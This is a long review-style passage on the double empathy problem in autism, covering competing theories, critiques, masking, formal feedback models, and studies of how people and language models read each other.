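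In this account, experience therefore matters more than resemblance. Your own mind is a useful model only for people who are like you, and only if you judge correctly where you and they lie in mind-space. An autistic teenager who has mostly met non-autistic people should have a mind-space centred on non-autistic minds and should find those minds easier to predict, as the preference study found. The account fits less well with the finding that autistic participants started from autistic tastes, unless they drew on themselves or on autistic people they knew. The same finding counts against Conway and colleagues' suggestion that autistic people may generalise too little from one person to another to form a good picture of the population.

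In *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) tested the link between judging what a person's mind is like and judging that person's mental states. They filmed eight people in mock job interviews and privately asked them about their thoughts, such as how well they believed they had done. Another 55 adults watched the films and estimated each person's traits and thoughts. To make viewers revise their first impressions, the researchers attached half of the written profiles to the wrong people.

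Viewers who judged people's traits more accurately also judged their thoughts more accurately, and those who better understood which personality traits go together were better at judging traits. Mind-space theory predicts both results, but attentive viewers might simply be better at all three tasks. The results also don't show whether spending a lifetime among a certain kind of people makes them easier to read.

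### Expectations that grow apart

Mind-space is mainly a theory about the person trying to understand someone else's mind. In *Beyond autism* (2017), Bolis, Balsters and colleagues proposed a theory about what happens between people over time, called the dialectical misattunement hypothesis. "Misattunement" means that the back-and-forth between people goes wrong, and "dialectical" refers to how individuals and their social surroundings keep shaping each other.

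The hypothesis builds on Bayesian theories of the brain, in which people combine prior expectations with new evidence and give more weight to whichever is more certain. In a simple version of this, the learning rate depends on two things:

learning rate = expected variation between people / (expected variation between people + noise in the evidence)

Someone who thinks most people are alike might set both numbers to 1, giving a learning rate of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Someone who expects people to differ widely might set the variation to 4 instead, giving 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Suppose both expect a rating of 4 and then see evidence for a 6. The first moves to 5 and the second to 5.6. So a person who underestimates how much others vary will be slow to learn about anyone unusual, even if their idea of the average is accurate.

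People can also reduce a prediction error by acting. Someone who finds parties confusing can learn how they work or stop going. Bolis and colleagues argue that as failed interactions add up, people's ways of predicting and interacting increasingly diverge. A child whose conversations go badly may have fewer of them, and so fewer chances to learn what other children expect. The other children also lose chances to learn about that child. Researchers have since begun to describe such feedback between two people mathematically.

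The hypothesis implies that learning what another person likes is much harder in everyday life than in the preference task, where participants see the right answer after every guess. An autistic teenager who is masking may say that a noisy party was fun, and a friend who believes this will wrongly conclude that the teenager likes noisy parties.

Bolis and colleagues predict that conversations will go more smoothly in matched pairs than in mixed ones. They also predict that conversations will work best when people have "tuned" them by adjusting what they expect of each other or how they communicate. Mixed pairs can make these adjustments too, so in their theory, dissimilarity isn't a permanent barrier.

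*Understanding and explaining differences across minds in social interaction* (Kamp, Bolis and Schilbach, 2025), a later defence of the hypothesis, cites a finding that the quality of a friendship is more closely linked to the difference between the two friends' levels of autistic traits than to the levels themselves. But this concerns how well friends get on, not how accurately they predict each other. The paper also cites evidence that autistic pairs move in time with each other more than mixed pairs do, whereas Efthimiou's team found no such difference.

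Both theories predict that experience helps, but they differ on when it should help most. For example, a non-autistic woman who grew up with two autistic brothers may have a mind-space that has adapted to autistic minds. If so, she should be better than most people at reading an autistic stranger on video, even though she doesn't resemble him. If instead she and her brothers have mainly become attuned to each other, her advantage should be greatest when she talks to them, and much of it may depend on what they have learned about her.

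Another test would be a conversation between two autistic strangers who have spent their lives among non-autistic people. Mind-space theory predicts that they would have little advantage in reading each other unless their minds are alike in the relevant ways. On the misattunement hypothesis, their conversation should still go more smoothly than one with a non-autistic stranger, because years of similar interactions have given them more similar expectations. The preference study fits the mind-space prediction better, but its participants never spoke to the teenagers they were learning about, so it can't test the prediction about conversation.

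## Can the hypothesis be tested? The theoretical dispute and the first formal models

The preference study's researchers first described their result as contradicting the double empathy problem, while their university described the same result as new evidence for it. If one result can be read both ways, the theory may be too vague to test. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) had already made this criticism in *The double empathy problem: A derivation chain analysis and cautionary note*, the first major critique of the idea.

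Livingston and colleagues call the double empathy problem a striking example of a weak derivation chain, the series of steps that leads from a theory to data. Researchers define a concept, choose a way to measure it, and predict what the measurements should be if the theory is true. If the concept is vague, almost any measurement can seem relevant, and nobody can say which results would count against the theory.

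### One name for several things

Their first objection is to the word "empathy". In an article for The Conversation, they use it to mean feeling another person's emotions, as distinct from "mentalising", or understanding what someone thinks. They say that many double empathy researchers never measure empathy. By their definition, this is true of nearly every experiment described so far. Those experiments measured whether people could recognise mocking in a triangle, guess what had happened to a stranger, retell a story or enjoy a conversation.

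The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the Cambridge study, non-autistic readers reported more empathy for the storytellers than autistic readers did, but they judged the storytellers' feelings no more accurately. People who believe that autistic people have less empathy and people who disagree could therefore both cite this study.

Part of this objection is only about words. Milton was writing about understanding, so the lack of measurements of shared feeling doesn't count against his theory. The more serious part is the jingle fallacy, psychologists' term for treating different things as the same because they share a name. A researcher who predicts that matched pairs will "connect" better can measure accuracy, rapport, speed, eye contact and interest in meeting again. With five independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone produces at least one significant difference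 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

Some of the critics' other arguments are weaker. They say the theory doesn't predict that spending time with different kinds of people increases empathy, but Milton did expect non-autistic people to learn how autistic people think when someone close to them is autistic. They also object that researchers rely on self-reports instead of expert evaluation. Self-reports are a poor measure of how well you understood someone else, but an expert observer doesn't know what that person felt either.

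Their warning about clinical practice seems right. According to the article, some researchers and doctors now claim that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties. Most of these experiments used students and online volunteers, so they can't support this claim about clinicians, who may have had years of practice.

Milton responded to the critique in a 2026 keynote, reported by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism. He said that the idea came from sociological theory, not psychological science, and agreed that it needs more refining. That is a fair defence of his 2012 paper, which didn't try to predict test scores, but it doesn't help the psychologists who have since used the idea to predict them.

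Milton and colleagues later defined the problem in a way that is easier to test. In this version, quoted in *The social self*, a breakdown in understanding can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. This is a claim about how often misunderstandings happen, so one misunderstanding between two autistic people can't refute it. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much the two people in each pair differ in disposition and compare rates of misunderstanding.

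Supporters also say that the critics have misdescribed the theory. *All the workplace is a stage* (Reed and Vogus, 2026) cites a reply by Kilgallon, Botha and colleagues, including Milton, that points to a 2022 statement that autistic people won't automatically connect with each other any more than two random non-autistic people would. This statement compares autistic pairs with non-autistic pairs but leaves out mixed pairs. It could be true even if, for example, autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs each understood each other 60% of the time and mixed pairs 40%. The theory therefore doesn't predict effortless understanding among autistic people, but it still predicts that matched pairs will do better than mixed ones.

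### Is the rival account any clearer?

*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies to the critics that if vague concepts count against Milton's theory, they also count against the deficit account, which claims that autistic people have too little empathy. Bollen had earlier reviewed autism research and found 31 conceptions of empathy in use, which varied along 12 dimensions.

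Bollen and van Grunsven see a similar problem with measurement. Researchers often treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as the sign of empathy. An autistic man who looks at the floor while a friend tells him about a bereavement may then score as indifferent, even if he is listening closely. They cite an analysis by Harrison's team, which found that questionnaires such as the Empathy Quotient may be better described as tests for autism. If so, low scores among autistic people are not evidence that they lack empathy.

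This is a good argument against the deficit account, but it doesn't answer the critics, because both theories could be too vague to test. The 31 conceptions of empathy support the critics' complaint that researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. The two sides disagree less about this than their tone suggests. Bollen and van Grunsven advise researchers who don't intend a moral judgement to consider a less loaded word than "empathy". They also recommend a list of 12 questions for working out what one means by "empathy".

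They disagree more deeply about what counts as evidence. Bollen and van Grunsven give a lot of weight to autistic people's own accounts, such as Sinclair's report that exchanges between autistic people can "flow freely and easily". They suspect empathy may be too complex to reduce to numbers.

Such accounts are good evidence of how an interaction feels, and they refute the idea that autistic people don't relate to anyone. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because people often can't tell when they have misunderstood. And if quantitative studies can't be used to test the theory, they can't be used to support it either, so its supporters would have to set aside the bear story as well as the failed replication. Bollen and van Grunsven accept part of this, since they deliberately leave out quantitative studies that count against the deficit account. But they also cite brain-imaging research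 on autistic, non-autistic and mixed pairs in the theory's favour.

Finally, Bollen and van Grunsven argue that if the two accounts are equally shaky, ethics should decide between them. Calling people unempathetic insults them, and they argue that this description has helped to justify harmful treatments and discredit what autistic people say about themselves. The critics had written that no causal evidence connects the double empathy problem to autistic people's mental health problems. Bollen and van Grunsven think this ignores the history of how others have treated autistic people.

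The ethical argument is a strong reason to demand good evidence before telling parents that their child lacks empathy. But it isn't evidence that an autistic support worker will understand an autistic client better than a non-autistic colleague would. If a service assigns staff on that assumption and it is wrong, the clients suffer. Autistic people might instead be slightly less accurate at reading others and also slightly harder to read, with no mismatch and no lack of empathy.

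### Masking as a defence

If sharing a neurotype helps, autistic people should understand each other better than most experiments with strangers have found. Bollen and van Grunsven reply that such findings don't necessarily contradict the theory. Autistic people grow up as a minority among people who teach and reward non-autistic ways of communicating, so they may mask even with each other, and they get little practice understanding other autistic people.

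This could explain the missing match effect, depending on what masking does. The next table starts with the invented pure-mismatch scores from the first section, in per cent correct, and adds three possibilities.

| Pattern | Autistic reads autistic | Non-autistic reads non-autistic | Autistic reads non-autistic | Non-autistic reads autistic | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mismatch | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
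| Masking makes autistic people harder for everyone to read | 60 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| Masking makes autistic people look non-autistic | 55 | 70 | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, and autistic readers have learned non-autistic ways | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If masking only hides what autistic people feel, it lowers both groups' scores with autistic targets and leaves the match effect at 15. So masking of this kind can't explain why researchers haven't found a match effect.

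Masking removes the match effect only if it makes autistic people express themselves as non-autistic people do. If it does, autistic readers lose their advantage with autistic targets, and non-autistic readers gain one. We would see the same pattern if autistic people were less accurate readers in general. A defender of the theory could use masking to explain the Belgian study of thoughts, where autistic readers did worse whether or not the target was autistic. But then the study can't be used to distinguish the mismatch account from the deficit account.

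In the last row, everybody reads everybody equally well. A defender of the theory could use this row to explain the Cambridge study, where neither group of readers was clearly more accurate. But then there is no misunderstanding to explain, and the theory becomes a claim about effort. Autistic people may well exhaust themselves to reach that equal accuracy, which would be important, but accuracy scores can't measure exhaustion.

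These options let the theory fit a match effect, a reader effect or no effect at all. Philosophers call the general problem holistic underdetermination. A prediction depends on other assumptions as well as the theory, so when it fails, researchers can always blame an assumption instead of the theory. This is sometimes right, but only if there is separate evidence that the assumption was false.

Reed and Vogus extend the defence to the workplace with what they call "performative relationality", a habit of managing one's feelings and behaviour to avoid breaking non-autistic norms. People may keep this up even with a colleague they know to be autistic.

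Their example comes from Reed's working life. Shortly before an important meeting with executives, she and another autistic colleague met to find out why the figures on a shared dashboard didn't match their company's results. She had learned that meetings go better when she is warm, so she began with small talk. He answered in single words and went straight to the data. She took him to be dismissive and uninterested in the work, and she thinks he may have found her questions inefficient and accusatory.

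The scene is believable, but it fits every account. Two non-autistic colleagues under the same pressure could have had the same meeting. Under the deficit account, we would also expect two autistic people to misread each other. Reed and Vogus acknowledge that the colleague's motives are their theoretical interpretation and that one vignette doesn't validate the idea. They also list other possible causes, including general anxiety, sensory needs and co-occurring conditions.

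### What would count against it?

Reed and Vogus accept that performative relationality shouldn't be the main explanation if two autistic people still misunderstand each other where there is little pressure to follow non-autistic norms. Researchers could test this by repeating the four-way experiments with autistic people filmed among autistic friends, or in a group that autistic people run. If masking has been hiding a match effect, the effect should appear there.

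Researchers could also measure masking directly. *The association between autistic traits and camouflaging* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which people with more autistic traits reported more camouflaging, another word for masking. The association was weaker among people with an autism diagnosis, so a person's autistic traits may be a fairly poor guide to how much they mask. Researchers would need to ask each person how much they masked, preferably in the conversation they just had.

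The masking defence makes a testable prediction: autistic people who mask more should be easier for non-autistic people to read and harder for other autistic people to read, so the match effect should be largest among those who mask least. If a large study found no match effect even among autistic people who had barely masked, with autistic readers who had plenty of autistic friends, neither masking nor lack of practice could explain the result. That would be strong evidence against the theory.

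The existing evidence gives only a tentative answer. Telling people that their partner is autistic should reduce the pressure to mask, and autistic pairs did report better rapport when they knew this. But in the 2025 story chains, where about two-thirds of people knew which kind of chain they were in, sharing a neurotype didn't help people retain more of the story.

### People missing from the experiments

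Almost all of this evidence comes from autistic people who can follow spoken or written instructions, rate feelings on a scale and, in many studies, hold a conversation with a stranger. Autistic people who don't speak, and those with an intellectual disability, are largely missing from the research.

Milton expects the problem to grow as people's dispositions diverge, so it should be greatest between a non-speaking autistic person and a stranger who has never met anyone like them. An experiment with articulate volunteers could miss the strongest evidence for the theory because its autistic and non-autistic groups may not differ much.

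But the same people also challenge the claim that a shared neurotype helps people understand each other. An autistic software engineer and a non-speaking autistic man who needs constant care share a diagnosis, but perhaps little of the outlook and experience that Milton calls disposition. The man's mother, who isn't autistic, may understand him far better than the engineer does, which would suggest that familiarity matters more than neurotype.

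Milton's position seems to allow for this. In his keynote, he said that people described as non-verbal often have musical or artistic abilities, and he mentioned the argument of Mel Baggs, a non-speaking autistic writer, that bodily movements can be a form of language. He also opposes "profound autism" as a category, partly because it adds little to a description of his own son's high support needs, and prefers individual assessments. But if we learn so little about a person from a diagnostic category, it is hard to see why a shared diagnosis should help us much in predicting whether two people will understand each other.

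Including people who don't speak would require a different way to measure accuracy, because most of these tasks rely on the target's own report. Observers could instead predict behaviour. For example, a non-speaking autistic man's parent, an autistic stranger and a non-autistic stranger could watch him choose between pairs of objects and guess his next choice. Nobody would have to describe a feeling, and the experiment would directly compare the effects of familiarity and shared neurotype.

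### Differences that begin in infancy

Masking and years of bad experiences can't explain differences that appear before either could have begun. In May 2026, a team led by Zang Yinyin and Wang Yin published a meta-analysis of social functioning in autism in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It is the largest to date, according to Peking University's *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026). The team grouped 22 components of social functioning into five domains: movement, emotion, inference, motivation and complex skills. Differences in motivation appear first, at around six months, followed by differences in movement, emotion and inference.

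This counts against any version of the theory in which autistic people differ socially only because others have misunderstood them. Early differences fit Milton's version, which says that two people who are already different will struggle to understand each other. A baby who looks at faces less may also get different responses from her parents, so the effects of a small initial difference could build up on both sides.

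The team also found that the domains depend on each other more strongly in autism. A child who moves unusually might play less with other children and so get less practice at working out what they want. If so, it would be a mistake to treat a low score on one test as a separate fault in theory of mind. The university adds that autistic people can improve with experience and by compensating.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that individuals differ, which few people on either side deny. But it can't show how much of the trouble between two people comes from the way their differences combine.

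### A feedback loop between two people

Calderoli, Varriale and Kapczinski (2026), in *A Distinct Communication Strategies Model of the Double Empathy Problem*, try to describe with equations how that could happen. In their model, each person expresses empathy in words and also nonverbally, through tone, face and posture. Each signal has a strength from 0 to 100. The listener combines them:

perceived empathy = c × verbal signal + (1 − c) × nonverbal signal

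Here c is the weight the listener gives to words. Calderoli and colleagues assume that autistic people give words more weight than non-autistic people do.

Suppose an autistic woman says something kind in a flat voice, so that her verbal signal is 80 and her nonverbal signal is 30. A listener with c = 0.8 perceives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70. A listener with c = 0.5 perceives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. If both expect 65, only the second feels slighted.

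The reverse can happen when a non-autistic person speaks. If he shows his kindness mostly through his manner, with a verbal signal of 55 and a nonverbal signal of 85, the four combinations give these results.

| | Autistic speaker (80 and 30) | Non-autistic speaker (55 and 85) |
|---|---|---|
| **Autistic listener, c = 0.8** | 70 | 61 |
| **Non-autistic listener, c = 0.5** | 55 | 70 |

In this invented example, matched listeners hear more empathy than they expect, and mixed listeners hear less. The match effect is (70 + 70 − 61 − 55) / 2 = 12, even though everyone is equally kind and able. A difference in communication style could therefore be enough to produce the double empathy problem.

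In the next step, a slight escalates because people who perceive less empathy than they expect become more defensive (more wary or hostile) and then express less empathy themselves. In the published simulations, a shortfall of 10 points makes a calm listener 1 point more defensive, and each point of defensiveness usually lowers both signals by 1.2.

In the invented conversation, the non-autistic man perceives 55, which is 10 points less than he expects, so his defensiveness rises to 1. His next signals fall to 53.8 and 83.8, and the autistic woman perceives 59.8 instead of 61. That is now 5.2 points less than she expects, so her defensiveness rises to 0.52 and her signals fall by about 0.6. He then perceives 54.4. If nothing interrupts them, this continues until neither shows any empathy, which Calderoli and colleagues call "empathy collapse".

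### When does the spiral stop?

Defensiveness also fades. In the simulations, each person forgets 2% of it per exchange. Whether a small upset dies out depends on which is stronger, the feedback or the forgetting. The stability conditions that Calderoli and colleagues use reduce to one inequality:

L < λ₁ × λ₂

Each λ is the share that one of the two people forgets per exchange. L, the loop gain, is the strength of the feedback. It equals the amount that one extra point of defensiveness in the first person adds to the second person's defensiveness, multiplied by the amount that one extra point in the second adds to the first's.

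With the simulations' basic settings, one extra point of defensiveness lowers both signals by 1.2, and a shortfall of 1.2 makes the partner 0.12 points more defensive. So L is 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144. Forgetting gives 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which is 36 times too small.

The ratio of 36 means that a 1-point rise in one person's defensiveness would eventually come back as 36 points, so it keeps growing. If the first person stays 1 point more defensive, the second gains 0.12 points per exchange until forgetting cancels the gain at 6 points, because 2% of 6 is 0.12. By the same reasoning, those 6 points would eventually add 36 to the first person. To recover, both people would have to forget more than 12% of their defensiveness per exchange.

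The condition describes small disturbances around a steady state. The loop operates only while both people feel short of empathy. If either is satisfied, that person's defensiveness fades and the loop breaks. Calderoli and colleagues also assume that people's expectations and the weight they give to words stay fixed, and that nobody learns from the conversation or clears up a misunderstanding, though real people can say "Sorry, I'm not annoyed, this is just my voice".

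The inequality doesn't measure how different the two people are. Two identical people can spiral into hostility if they are quick to take offence. Easy forgiveness can let even very different people get along. A mismatch matters only if it starts or strengthens the loop.

### What the simulations leave out

Calderoli and colleagues ran 120 simulated conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person. They varied how defensive the autistic person was at the start, and how quickly that person's words lost warmth compared with their tone and manner. Twenty of the conversations collapsed. None did when the autistic person's words lost warmth more slowly than their tone and manner.

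These simulations don't test the mismatch that is supposed to cause the trouble. Both of the non-autistic person's signals start at 100 and fall at the same rate. At 10 points of defensiveness, for example, both are 88. An autistic listener who gives words a weight of 0.75 perceives 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 88 = 88, and any other weight would give the same answer. The autistic listener's preference for words therefore has no effect in any of the 120 conversations.

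When the autistic person's words and manner also fade equally, the two simulated people differ only in their initial defensiveness. They are effectively a matched pair, but they still collapse if one of them starts with a defensiveness of 8.

Calderoli and colleagues write in their introduction that pairs of the same neurotype don't break down in this way, but they report simulations only of mixed pairs. The same equations also give the loop strength for matched pairs, which is compared here with the loop strength for two non-autistic people.

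| Autistic person's words | Autistic pair | Mixed pair | Non-autistic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fade half as fast as manner** | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Fade twice as fast as manner** | 3.06 | 1.50 | 1 |

The mixed pair is in the middle both times. With these settings, the feedback depends mainly on how the autistic person expresses empathy under stress, so it behaves more like a target effect than a mismatch. Calderoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that a person's vulnerability to collapse doesn't depend on the partner's characteristics. That is an odd result for a model of a two-sided problem. They also describe keeping up verbal empathy under stress as a trainable skill, though they advise non-autistic partners to acknowledge people more explicitly in words too.

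The figures also seem to conflict. When the autistic person's words fade at 0.7 times the rate of their manner, none of the main simulations collapse, even from a starting defensiveness of 8. But a separate search with the same setting found a tipping point of 7.13, so the simulations starting at 8 should have collapsed if both used the same rules.

The equations are more useful than the simulations. They show that mismatch could be enough to cause misunderstanding, as in the example of the kind remark in a flat voice, but not that it explains what happens between real people. *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* argues more broadly that formal models are neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing between theories that fit the same evidence. Building a model can still force researchers to state what they expect, and Calderoli and colleagues do this better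 than most people on either side of the dispute.

Calderoli and colleagues propose filming actors who combine supportive or unsupportive words with a warm or cold manner. If viewers rate supportive words in a cold manner at 70, and unsupportive words in a warm manner at 30, they give words a weight of about 0.7. Calderoli and colleagues say that if autistic viewers don't give words more weight than non-autistic viewers do, a core assumption of the model is false. Masking couldn't easily explain that result, because the people on screen would be actors and the viewers would only be giving ratings.

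### Adjusting to a partner

In the feedback model, people can only become more or less defensive. *Interpersonal Adjustment as An Account for Communication Challenges* instead looks at how partners change their behavior as they learn about each other. It separates how much two people differ in autistic traits overall from how well each adjusts to the other from moment to moment.

The 152 participants worked in pairs. In some pairs both people had few autistic traits, in others both had many, and in the rest one had few and the other many. Partners had to invent a new system of signals to coordinate on concepts in real time, so neither could rely on a familiar code. Partners with different levels of traits adjusted to each other less, and their signals varied more. Across the study, partners who adjusted more gave more correct joint answers, enjoyed the interaction more and were more eager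 to interact again.

This addresses two of the critics' complaints. The difference in traits measures how unlike two people are, regardless of whether they misunderstand each other, and the prediction could have failed. The result is among the better recent evidence for mismatch, but two people with similar total scores on a questionnaire aren't necessarily alike. One might score high because they love routine, and another because they find conversation difficult.

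The pairs also differed in traits, not diagnosis, so the result may not apply to autistic and non-autistic people. When researchers paired people by diagnosis in the figure-matching task, matched pairs were no more efficient than mixed ones. Those partners could use ordinary language, which may have made their differences easier to overcome than if they had needed to invent signals.

Adjustment statistically accounted for the link between differences in traits and poorer coordination. This fits the idea that partners with different traits coordinate worse because they adjust less to each other, but failure could also affect how much they adjust. Partners who keep getting wrong answers may stop trying to adapt, or may keep changing their signals because nothing has worked. An experimenter could test this by falsely telling some pairs that they are failing. If those pairs then adjust less,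 poor adjustment is at least partly a result of failure.

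## People and AI models reading each other

Some autistic people now use AI to help them understand non-autistic people. They ask language models such as ChatGPT, which have learned to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes autistic users who use ChatGPT to translate both ways between their own way of communicating and that of non-autistic people. One of them liked that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly".

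*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) cites a study in which participants preferred a chatbot to a human adviser on workplace communication, partly for its structured answers and earnest tone. But people can like advice that is wrong, so the assumptions about autism in the models' answers matter.

### What language models assume about autism

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play all four students in a group assignment. In each of 120 runs, the researchers described one student as autistic and told the other three about it. After each conversation between two students, the model answered questions as each of them.

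| | Non-autistic students, about the autistic one | Autistic student, about the non-autistic ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated the other differently because of neurotype** | 77% | 39% |
| **Had difficulties because of the other's neurotype** | 35% | 76% |

When the question didn't mention autism, the non-autistic students reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with the autistic student and 43% of those with each other. In the written answers, the non-autistic students were patient, checked on the autistic student's progress and explained things clearly, and the autistic student was grateful. The model described such support as "often necessary" but didn't describe the non-autistic students as having comparable needs. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent and non-autistic people as responsible for making the collaboration work.

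The written answers support this conclusion better than the percentages do. In experiments with real people, autistic participants also rated mixed company lower than their non-autistic partners did, so the difference between 76% and 35% is at least in the right direction. The researchers also asked outright whether autism had caused problems, which encourages a stereotyped answer. They didn't run the study with a different label, and the model might have produced the same considerate classmates if one student had been described as deaf or new to the country.

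*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly which speaker a model blames for a misunderstanding. The researchers gave GPT-4o 300 two-line dialogues, which autistic advisers had reviewed and revised, and asked whether either speaker needed to improve. In one dialogue, the first speaker asks "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and the second replies "Yes, I checked." Both contributed to the misunderstanding, because the first wanted to know about the tickets but asked about the checking, and the second answered only the literal question. The model generally faulted the literal or direct speaker and rarely the other. When the prompt mentioned autism and neurodiversity, it more often answered that neither speaker needed to improve.

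Some of the dialogues are a less fair test. In another, someone thinking of taking up photography is told, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up," which many autistic people would also find rude.

### Coaching the non-autistic side

Other researchers use language models to teach non-autistic people to adapt. For *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), 30 non-autistic adults chatted with "Alex", a simulated autistic partner. In the scenario, they had just brought home Thai food on Alex's Friday pizza night. Half of the participants also saw a bar showing Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be feeling, and suggestions for what to write.

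Before and after the chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules, and that people with good intentions don't need to change how they communicate. Agreement fell by 0.63 points in the coached group and rose by 0.30 in the uncoached group (p = 0.02 for the difference). The coached group also needed fewer turns, with a median of 8 against 11. That is 27% fewer, though the abstract gives 37%, which is roughly how many more turns the uncoached group took.

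No autistic person took part in the study, so its result can't directly support double empathy theory, as Tang and colleagues write that it does. Alex was GPT-4o-mini, which Park's team found to portray autistic people as dependent, and the same model classified users' messages to set the stress bar. Participants may have learned to suit their messages to GPT-4o-mini's portrayal of an autistic person. The study does suggest that a few minutes of explanation can make people less inclined to blame only one side, at least straight afterwards.

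Users may not notice if the simulated partner is unrealistic. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a similar tool, tested with 12 non-autistic people. They reported learning about autistic communication, and most thought the tool portrayed autism accurately. The paper treats this as a warning that people may readily accept false portrayals. The obvious next test is to have coached and uncoached people talk to real autistic partners, then ask those partners how well each person understood them.

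### From neurotypes to AI models

Researchers who apply the double empathy problem to AI have mostly written about how AI systems treat autistic people. Park and colleagues propose it as a principle for designing language models, but deny that the models themselves have empathy or social understanding. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) uses the idea to question whose behaviour the makers of human-like AI count as human. In *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care*, Niederlohmann (2026) argues, without new data, that clinicians who expect warmth and eye contact may record a reserved patient as uncooperative, and that AI systems may then learn from those records. Niederlohmann also notes critics' warning against using double empathy to explain every social mismatch.

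A more ambitious argument treats people and AI models as the two mismatched parties:

1. People predict others partly by assuming that the others are like themselves.
2. Modest differences between human minds already cause misreading.
3. AI models differ from people far more than people differ from one another.
4. So people will misread AI models, and the models will misread people.

The argument concerns how large the differences are, and doesn't imply that autistic people resemble machines.

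The first premise has reasonable support, since both groups in the preference study started from the tastes typical of their own neurotype. But they also learned from feedback, so the assumption that others are like oneself needn't last.

The second premise is much weaker than it sounds, and the human experiments support it better for comfort than for accuracy. In the Cambridge study of feelings, the match effect was probably between zero and 0.09, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. If an AI model differed from you ten times as much as a person of the other neurotype does, and misreading grew in proportion, the effect would be between zero and 0.9. Even if we knew that "ten times" was right, the human evidence would fit both a model that is as easy to read as a person and one that is almost unreadable.

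Whether the third premise is true depends on what we compare. A language model has no body or childhood, and it works very differently from a brain. But its mistakes can resemble people's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered 71% of everyday reasoning problems correctly. The kinds of problem people found hard were mostly also hard for gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model, with a correlation of 0.89. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right, but their successes and failures were less like people's. Models may therefore become less human-like in this respect as they improve, though a human expert's mistakes probably differ from a beginner's too.

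With premises this uncertain, it is better to measure directly how well people and models predict each other.

### How well people predict AI models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

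For most pairs of questions, seeing how a model did on one didn't change people's predictions about the other. When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. After one model worked out where a player ended up when some football players swapped positions, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded puzzle about the same team, but it failed. People would probably make the same prediction about a person who solved the first puzzle, and they would usually be right.

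Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. They trained a program on the survey answers to estimate what people would believe, and scored each belief b, the estimated chance that the model is right, as follows:

score = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The weight α sets how much it matters to expect a wrong answer. If b is 0.8 and the model is wrong, the score is 0.2 when α is 1 and 19.8 when α is 99. An α of 99 represents someone who would use the model only if they were at least 99% sure its answer was right. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so the final score is between 0 and 1.

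GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1 (0.569) and the worst when α was 99 (0.379). MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* therefore reported that more capable models tend to do worse than smaller ones when the stakes are high. But the best model when α was 99, the much weaker Alpaca, scored only 0.392. At that setting, nearly the whole score comes from wrong answers, so these figures mean that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. People are substantially overconfident in the models, but by almost the same amount for strong and weak ones.

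It may also have little to do with AI, since a person who answers several hard questions correctly will tempt us to trust their next answer too. To show that people misread models in particular, we need to run the same test with people in place of the models. Mobile World Live's *Researchers seek LLM baseline in human interactions* reports that participants were less able to generalise about language models than about other people. This comparison would be the closest thing here to evidence of a mismatch, but the paper's main results concern only models.

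### Judging a model by its explanations

People can usually judge a chatbot by its explanations as well as by whether its answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

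For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from a model, people had more confidence in the correct one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low, did help. This suggests that part of the problem is how models word their answers, which developers can change, and that people can interpret signals of confidence when the answers include them.

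Most participants knew little about the topics, and on the multiple-choice questions their own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. They might have had just as much trouble noticing when a fluent human was wrong. The experiment shows that people misjudge models but, like Vafa's, it doesn't show that they do so because models are unlike people.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed how it would answer a changed version of the question. In a second round, they also saw an explanation of the first answer.

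| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence, from 1 to 5** | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| **All predictions correct** | 61.4% | 63.4% |
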